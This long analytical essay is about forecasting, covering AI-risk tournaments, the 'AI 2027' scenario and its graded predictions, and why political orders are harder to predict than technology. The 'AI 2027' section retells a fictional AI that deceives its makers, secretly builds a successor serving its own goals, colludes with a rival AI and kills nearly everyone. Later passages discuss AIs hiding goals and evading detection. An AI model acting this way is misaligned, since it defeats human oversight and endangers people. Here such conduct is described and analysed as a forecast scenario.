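- Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

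The specialists in both fields predicted more change than the superforecasters did, which was the right direction for AI but the wrong one for hydrogen. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more of it. If so, the specialists' better record on AI is weaker evidence of insight than it seems.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

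Later forecasts of AI show much the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups and with his own, which were too slow. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

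### Accuracy in the short run and beliefs about 2100

The Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided the forecasters into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is not very surprising, because accuracy differed little between the groups of forecasters and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. A much longer series of questions might still reveal a connection. But even a strong one would need careful interpretation, since someone can forecast test scores well without knowing whether an AI that passes every test would attack its makers.

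Forecasters with good records don't always agree. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader compares the tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters. The two groups answered differently worded questions, but the reader thinks the gap between their forecasts is large enough to suggest a real disagreement.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and specialists at 9 per cent. The question has a clear test, since anyone can check what Bostrom has said. But it is about whether a capability has arrived, so a "yes" would not settle the dispute about extinction.

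### Two camps and a thousand years

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" participants, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the "sceptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

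A gap that large is hard to close with a few near-term questions. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Even strong evidence, ten times as likely if the risk is real, would raise the estimate only to about 1.2 per cent.

The camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave about a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that period, and the median concerned participant gave about 40 per cent. On these figures, the camps disagree much more about whether disaster will come this century than about whether AI is dangerous in the end.

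The comparison exaggerates how much the two camps agreed, though. The thousand-year question covered a wider range of bad outcomes, including a world in which people survive but live badly, which a sceptic might find easier to imagine than extinction. Two people can also give similar odds of a bad outcome while having different outcomes in mind. So the study is reasonable evidence that the sceptics did not think AI would be safe forever, but it does little to show that the two camps expected the same kind of world.

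### The story of "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next and writing down their best guess, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed Hanson's book, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

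| Date | Event in the story |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a meal or write code but are unreliable |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI companies' research |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model |
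| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human programmers |
| September 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers |
| October 2027 | A newspaper reports that the newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers |

A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves its interests, and officials come to rely on the successor's advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which is really a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. By 2035 it has covered the Earth with laboratories and data centres and is spreading through the solar system.

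In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, catch it lying and shut it down. They then build a series of safer models whose reasoning they can read, at least at first. America and China make a treaty, and around 2030 a bloodless coup in China leads to elections. Countries join a world government that uses the United Nations name but is clearly under American control.

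The two votes differ because two people change their minds, and they lead to very different outcomes. The race ending leads to a singleton run by a machine. The slowdown ending looks more like an ordinary political order, but Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that it is unfinished because the committee still controls the AIs. The committee must eventually hand that control to democratic institutions or use it against them, and if it used it against them, it could probably keep power indefinitely. They call both outcomes plausible. The story therefore has at least three possible settled orders, and they don't assign a probability to any of them.

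"AI 2027" says its forecast becomes less certain as it goes on. Through the end of 2026, it mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and the report says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. By October 2027, it guesses at the strategy of machines smarter than the forecasters, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

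Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead, and they think its technical assumptions are optimistic. The slowdown ending is closer to a conditional forecast of roughly how people would keep control if they did.

Even the race ending is improbable in its details. In the story, the AIs first pursue things like power as a means, then come to pursue them for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the five writers, recalls giving this "maybe 10% or 20%" and says that any specific goal would be unlikely. His estimate limits the chance of the ending as written to about 20 per cent, but the chance of extinction could be higher, because an AI with some other goal might still kill everyone.

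### How the early steps scored

The first outside check was favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that by the end of September 2025 AI companies had essentially achieved everything due by August, and put progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". Since the scenario began in April, the companies had taken six months to do five months' work. That is about 83 per cent of the predicted pace, and the delay would grow if that pace continued.

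Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, did the sum for many quantities at once. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, by their own judgment. Some of the individual results were these:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
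|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming test had stood at 72 per cent when the story began, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

The overall figure depends heavily on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gives 58 to 66 per cent. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median prediction was at 84 per cent. It was also somewhat unclear what they had forecast. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Progress on that measure was at 104 per cent of the pace in the forecasters'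 model, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. To their credit, they reported both figures, and their grading does not seem self-serving.

At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. At 75 per cent, it would happen roughly between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the 65 per cent estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

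### The dates move out and back

The forecasters' own dates have moved by years in both directions. When they published "AI 2027", 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note they added in November 2025. Many readers had missed that a forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half its probability after that year.

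In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", released a new model. Its central estimates are May 2031 for the automation of programming and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before, according to Isshiki's article in the Japanese technology press, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

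The largest change came less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of "AI 2027". In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

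All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Good forecasters should change their forecasts when surprising evidence arrives, but much of this change depends on one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but many of the methods started from the same recent acceleration. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

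Other observers disagree about the evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on the work its staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than "AI 2027" would imply. Naam argues that tests with clear right answers overstate AI's abilities because real work is messier. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. These views may be closer than they seem, since AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic while still failing at many long tasks at OpenAI.

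All these forecasts are about when AI will reach a certain capability, such as that of an automated coder, a superhuman researcher or a machine that surpasses every expert. Most of the early steps that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded are also about capabilities, though a few are about money and data centres. The forecast dates moved four years later and then most of the way back, but in that time nobody learned whether a committee would shut down a dangerous model, or what it would do with a safe one.

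### What a correct step can confirm

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on two rival hypotheses, *A* and *B*:

odds of *A* against *B* afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if *A*) / P(evidence if *B*)

The two endings of "AI 2027" share every step up to October 2027. Those steps have probability 1 under either ending, so seeing them come true does not change the odds between the endings. Someone who thought extinction twice as likely as an American-led world government before the steps came true should still think so afterwards.

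The early steps can still make both endings more or less likely relative to other futures. The next table uses invented starting probabilities and an assumed one-in-four chance that a world with much slower AI development would produce the same early steps before progress stalled.

| Future | Before | Chance of the early steps | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | 20% | 100% | 29% |
| Slowdown ending | 10% | 100% | 14% |
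| Equally fast AI, some other order | 30% | 100% | 43% |
| Much slower AI | 40% | 25% | 14% |

The early steps had a 70 per cent chance overall, so once they happen, every future with fast AI becomes more likely by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A reader who dismissed "AI 2027" because they thought AI would never advance so quickly now has good reason to take it more seriously. But the probability of the third row rises by the same proportion as that of the first two. That row includes the lasting inequality that Trammell and Patel predict, the liberal order that Goldstein and Salib hope for, and another AI Futures Project story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rival companies are only a month behind OpenBrain.

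If further steps ruled out slow AI completely, the race ending's probability would rise to 20/60, or 33 per cent. Correct predictions about capabilities could not raise it any higher. Raising it further would require evidence that is more likely under one ending than another.

Suppose a leading company finds signs that its best model is deceiving people and stops using it for several months. If the chance of this is 60 per cent in worlds heading for something like the slowdown ending and 10 per cent in worlds heading for the race ending, then seeing it happen would shift the odds from two to one in favour of the race ending to three to one against it. One such decision would be stronger evidence about which ending to expect than even a large number of test scores.

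Dates may matter too, because people who have less time to prepare are more likely to lose control. Lifland and colleagues argue along these lines in their November update. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, so they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right, early arrival makes the race ending more likely, but that conclusion rests on their argument about alignment, which is not tested by correct predictions about programming ability. In the story, both endings have the same dates up to the vote.

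Some of the events after the vote would not distinguish the two endings either. In both, AI manages job losses so skilfully that people are glad to be replaced, economic growth soars, new medicines arrive every week, and America and China install a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. An ordinary citizen in 2029 would see peace and prosperity in either ending. In the race ending, most people believe until mid-2030 that the alignment problem has been solved.

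Researchers inside the company have a better chance of telling the difference. In the slowdown ending, they isolate several copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions about its earlier work, and find that the copies contradict one another. In the race ending, the warning signs disappear after hasty retraining, and this reassures the committee. Such a test would have to distinguish an AI that has stopped deceiving its makers from one that has become better at it.

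## Why technology and political order differ as objects of forecast

"AI 2027" extends existing trends to predict AI's abilities through 2026, but which of its two endings occurs depends on how two committee members vote. Several other forecasts also divide into a technical or economic part and a social or political part.

| Forecast | Technical or economic part | Social or political part |
|---|---|---|
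| Keynes, 1930 | Incomes rose about as much as he expected | Working hours stayed far above fifteen a week |
| Russell, 1945–51 | The Soviet bomb and the fusion bomb arrived much as he expected | Neither ruin nor world government came by 2000 |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Fewer than half of their innovations arrived by 2000 | The great powers avoided a major war, but the Soviet Union broke up |
| Tetlock's forecasters, 1988 and 1997 | Not part of the study | Good on nuclear weapons over 25 years, much weaker on borders |
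| Risk tournament, 2022 | AI advanced faster than expected, and green technology more slowly | Too early to score |
| "AI 2027", 2025 | Progress ran at roughly 65 to 75 per cent of the predicted pace | Too early to score |

Keynes's and Russell's forecasts fit the common belief that technology and economics are easier to forecast than politics, but the pattern is much less clear in the other rows.

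### Has technology really been easier?

The scores suggest the opposite. Because the lists of questions differed in difficulty, it helps to compare each forecaster with someone who quoted the base rate every time:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as accurate as the base rate has a skill of 0. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill was about 0.5 and the border forecasters' was about 0.1. If Kahn and Wiener meant that each innovation had a 90 per cent chance, their error was about 1.8 times that of the base-rate forecast, which gives them a skill of about −0.8.

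This comparison is still not fair. The probabilities attributed to Kahn and Wiener are guesses based on loose wording. Tetlock and colleagues chose political questions that someone might get right. The nuclear questions had a fixed test, whereas experts graded the innovations by opinion. A fair comparison would require the same people to give probabilities on both technology and politics, over the same period, for questions that were equally uncertain at the start. None of the scored collections meets these conditions.

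Forecast accuracy also varies widely within each subject. Kahn and Wiener did well only on computing, and many of the other innovations they predicted arrived late or never. Tetlock's forecasters did much better on nuclear proliferation than on border changes. Kahn and Wiener's estimate of China's population in 2000 was also more accurate than most of their forecasts of inventions. So "technology is predictable and politics is not" is a poor rule. The reasons people give for the difference are more useful, because most of them also help to explain the exceptions.

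### Knowledge accumulates, but regimes can be reversed

Engineers seldom forget how to make a laser, so a forecast that lasers will exist by 2000 stays true once someone builds one. But a country can become a democracy in 1975 and stop being one before 2000, which would make a forecast that it will be a democracy in 2000 false.

Suppose an invention has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it exists after 50 years is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. Now suppose a dictatorship has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming a democracy, and a democracy has the same chance of falling. After 50 years, a country that began as a dictatorship has only about a 50 per cent chance of being a democracy, and waiting longer will not raise it. The chance that the country has been a democracy at some point is 92 per cent, the same as for the invention. Part of the reason technology is easier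 to forecast may therefore be that people often ask whether an invention will have appeared by some date, but ask what kind of government a country will have on that date.

People can also stop using a technology. No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired in 2003, although engineers still know how to build such aircraft. And some political changes are hard to undo. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. That such reversals are rare may be one reason why the nuclear forecasts held up better over 25 years than those about borders.

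### Many developers and a few leaders

If 100 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of solving a problem this year, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and a forecaster doesn't need to know which. But if the outcome depends on a single ruler, the forecaster has to know something about that ruler.

AI has far fewer leading developers than that, but even a few can make progress steadier. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, as Sarma and colleagues note, four companies released major new models, and each briefly claimed the top position on some tests. A month's delay at any one of them would have made little difference to what AI could do by the end of the year. (A shortage of chips could have delayed all four, so their chances were not really independent.)

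Averaging also helps population forecasts, which do well partly because they add up the decisions of millions of families. But the fate of eastern Europe in 1989 depended heavily on whether a few leaders would order troops to fire. An essay in The New York Review of Books on histories of that year mentions a crackdown like the one in Tiananmen Square as an alternative that seemed real at the time. A political order imposed after a breakthrough in AI might depend on even fewer people.

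### Some quantities have a long record

Farmer and Lafond could test their method on solar panels because people had recorded the prices for decades. With such a record, a forecaster can measure past errors and make corrections every year. Sarma and colleagues see real predictive information in trends in computing power and in scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it.

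Sarma and colleagues note, though, that models often score near the maximum on leading AI tests within two years, after which the tests no longer separate good models from better ones. Measures of political order usually depend on experts' judgment, and the result can depend on whether one counts countries or people, as with Fukuyama's claim. A forecaster who predicts "permanent inequality" can at least track figures for wealth, but nobody has agreed on a measure for "a world controlled by machines".

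### Forecasts that change what happens

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a healthy bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He thought wars could start in a similar way, when two countries believe war is inevitable and arm against each other. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which people's response to a prediction stops it from coming true.

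A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose that when people believe a disaster has probability *p*, their precautions change the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If the forecaster announces 60 per cent, the true figure falls to 30 per cent, but a forecast of 40 per cent remains accurate even after people act on it.

Merton's bank is a harder case because a forecast of either failure or survival comes true if everyone believes it. Studying the bank's accounts therefore won't reveal which forecast is right.

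In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, the philosopher McDonough (2021) suggests that Marx's forecast of revolution defeated itself because capitalists could read Marx and change their practices in time. This is plausible but hard to check, since workers and voters were also demanding reforms. Russell's forecast of ruin or world government was partly a warning. If it helped make leaders more careful, he deserves some credit for its failure, which a Brier score can't reflect.

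These effects also apply to technology. According to a biography of Merton on Econlib, warnings of mass starvation helped spur the advances in farming that made it unlikely. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in the inevitability of transformative AI pressures people to build it first, which could help make the belief come true. Reactions probably help forecasts of profitable technologies come true more often than they hinder them, because investors fund the technologies. Reactions to warnings of political disaster are more likely to keep the warnings from coming true.

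### Why 1989 surprised almost everyone

In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of why revolutions are so surprising. He argued that people who hate their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification (Kuran, 1989).

In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and punishments for taking that side, which depend on how many others have taken it. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. Those who hate the government most speak out first, which makes it a little safer for others to do the same. A small event can therefore bring down a government that seemed to have almost everyone's support.

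Even people with excellent information have misjudged such situations. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, told close associates that the Shah would put it down. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older people like himself would not live to see the revolution in Russia.

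In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already shown how little it might take to change the outcome. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts by breaking a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

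If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window, nobody would join in, and the riot would end with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is

*r*(next step) = *F*(*r*(now))

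where *r* is the share of the crowd already rioting and *F*(*r*) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The riot stops growing when the two are equal.

The result does not depend on having exactly one person at each threshold. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By this rule, the riot stops at five or six people if the standard deviation is 12.2, but practically everyone joins if it is 12.3. No opinion poll could measure a difference that small, even if everyone answered honestly.

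Kuran later used the same mechanism of hidden preferences to explain the revolutions of 1989. Ordinary people had not seen them coming. In a 1989 survey reproduced by the online archive German History in Documents and Images, only 23 per cent of West Germans expected German reunification in the foreseeable future. Germany reunified in October 1990.

Kuran deserves some credit for publishing the theory before the Wall fell. But he predicted only that revolutions would keep surprising people, and did not identify the next one. His theory is also hard to refute, because a quiet country fits it whether its people are content or frightened. *The New York Review of Books* quotes a scholar as saying of 1989 that no one foresaw it "but everyone could explain it afterward". That remark also applies to explanations based on hidden preferences.

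Granovetter's example also exaggerates how fragile a crowd is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, note that his article did not include any empirical test, and that he assumed people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, the chance that a person joins is

1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the group already taking part, and a higher *m* means less randomness. With *m* at 0.2, a person with threshold 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining a single rioter. The altered crowd has two such people, so there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them joins at the next step, and others may join too. The missing threshold hardly matters any more. Macy and Evtushenko found that small amounts of individual randomness made most of the unpredictability disappear.

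They also found that the same randomness can start a revolt in a group with nobody willing to go first, and suggest that this might explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Because the evidence comes from simulations, it shows how such a surprise could happen, not how those two did. Thresholds also apply outside politics. Granovetter applied them to the spread of inventions, and people who wait for their neighbours to buy a product can make its sales just as hard to predict.

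### Popper's argument, and the trends that survive it

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.

The second premise is the important one. To predict a discovery in detail, a forecaster would already have to know what the discoverer will find. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Naimisha Forest's blog post about the preface, uses the internet as an example. If someone had known in 1957 exactly how the internet would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

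This premise counts against forecasts of technology even more directly than against forecasts of politics, since new technology depends on new knowledge. Yet Farmer and Lafond forecast the falling cost of solar panels fairly well without knowing which improvements would lower it. The journalist Samuel Brittan therefore went too far when he wrote, in a review that the publisher Routledge quotes, that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

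Forecasting a trend doesn't require foreseeing the discoveries behind it, just as a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Believers in a coming "singularity", a point at which technological progress transforms humanity, rely on the same reasoning. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil argued that each technology eventually reaches a plateau but another takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

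The reply is sound as long as the trend continues and the forecaster doesn't apply it to something else. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Popper's argument weakens political forecasts more than technological ones, because political order often depends on what people discover and not only on how fast they discover it. A nineteenth-century forecaster could have projected steady improvement in explosives without foreseeing that one bomb would destroy a city, or that great powers would avoid fighting one another as a result. But Popper accepted conditional predictions in economics, and wrote that he had ruled out historical prediction only to the extent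 that the growth of knowledge may influence events.

### Where a technology forecast becomes a political one

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. *Capability* begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* begins when people put that ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on jobs, productivity, security or relations between countries become large enough to measure.

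The stages can be decades apart. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in two months. Even so, forecasts for different stages can differ by years and all be right.

A forecast usually becomes political during deployment. Consider a machine that can police a city:

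- A forecast that engineers will be able to build it is about capability, and trends in cost and performance are good evidence.
- A forecast that cities will use it is about deployment, and also depends on voters, courts and police unions.
- A forecast that rulers will no longer need the loyalty of human officers is about social transformation, and depends on who commands the machines.
- A forecast that nobody will ever remove those rulers is about a settled order, which goes beyond all three stages.

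Many forecasts of life after AI start with a forecast about technology and end with one about political order. Good evidence for the first is often weak evidence for the second. Trammell and Patel, for example, start from machines that can replace all human labour and end with a permanent distribution of wealth. Trends in AI can support their starting point, but their conclusion also requires a forecast about taxes and property.

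Technology and politics overlap. Governments can ban or fund research, so even capability is partly political. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own deployment. Deployment might then take months instead of decades, leaving people less time to make the political choices, but someone or something would still make them.

### If machines could enforce the order

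Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the forces that brought down earlier governments. If they are right, how long a political order lasts might become an engineering question, like how long a bridge will stand.

The case for this view is that most of the old sources of political surprise depend on people dying, changing their minds or hiding what they think. Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that if people's preferences were "written on their foreheads", we would easily see a revolution coming. A government whose AI could infer private opinions would nearly have that advantage. It could look for the few people whose example would encourage everyone else, and in Granovetter's first crowd it would need to remove only the person with threshold 1. Loyal machines would not join the crowd or refuse an order to disperse it.

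The government's opponents could not rely on Popper's argument either. He ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge influences events, and this government could ban research. Every past regime depended on mortal leaders and on soldiers who might disobey, so how long those regimes lasted is poor evidence of how long a machine-run order would last.

Critics can reply that people would have to create such an order before machines could enforce it. Until then, rivals could resist, allies could quarrel, and leaders could decide they didn't want it. The whole historical record, including the American nuclear monopoly, applies to that period.

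Machines might also bring back some of the old problems. An AI that hides its goals while its makers are stronger would be acting like Kuran's citizens, and it might hide them better. Copies of one mind would probably have the same threshold for turning against their ruler. If each of 100 copies would turn as soon as one other did, all of them would look loyal until a fault or a successful hack turned the first, and then the rest would follow. The members of a human police force have different thresholds, so their rulers are more likely to see some early desertions and have time to react.

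An AI running a political order would also have to decide whether to keep learning. Popper claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, an AI that keeps making discoveries can't be sure what it will later conclude. It would avoid this problem if it stopped learning, but then it might be unable to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw.

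The mistakes of people who thought an order was secure may be relevant even if the lifespans of old regimes are not. In 1945 Orwell thought the atomic bomb would leave oppressed peoples unable to revolt, which is close to what some writers now expect of AI. The CIA thought the Shah's police could handle the demonstrations of 1977. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a much more detailed mechanism than Orwell did, so their argument deserves more weight, but like him they are describing an order that nobody has observed.

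The historical record therefore seems highly relevant to whether anyone will establish such an order, but much less relevant to how long it would last if the machines worked as intended. Whether they would is a technical question, but not an easy one. Engineers can estimate how long a bridge will stand because they have watched thousands of others age, but the first machine-enforced order would have no predecessors.
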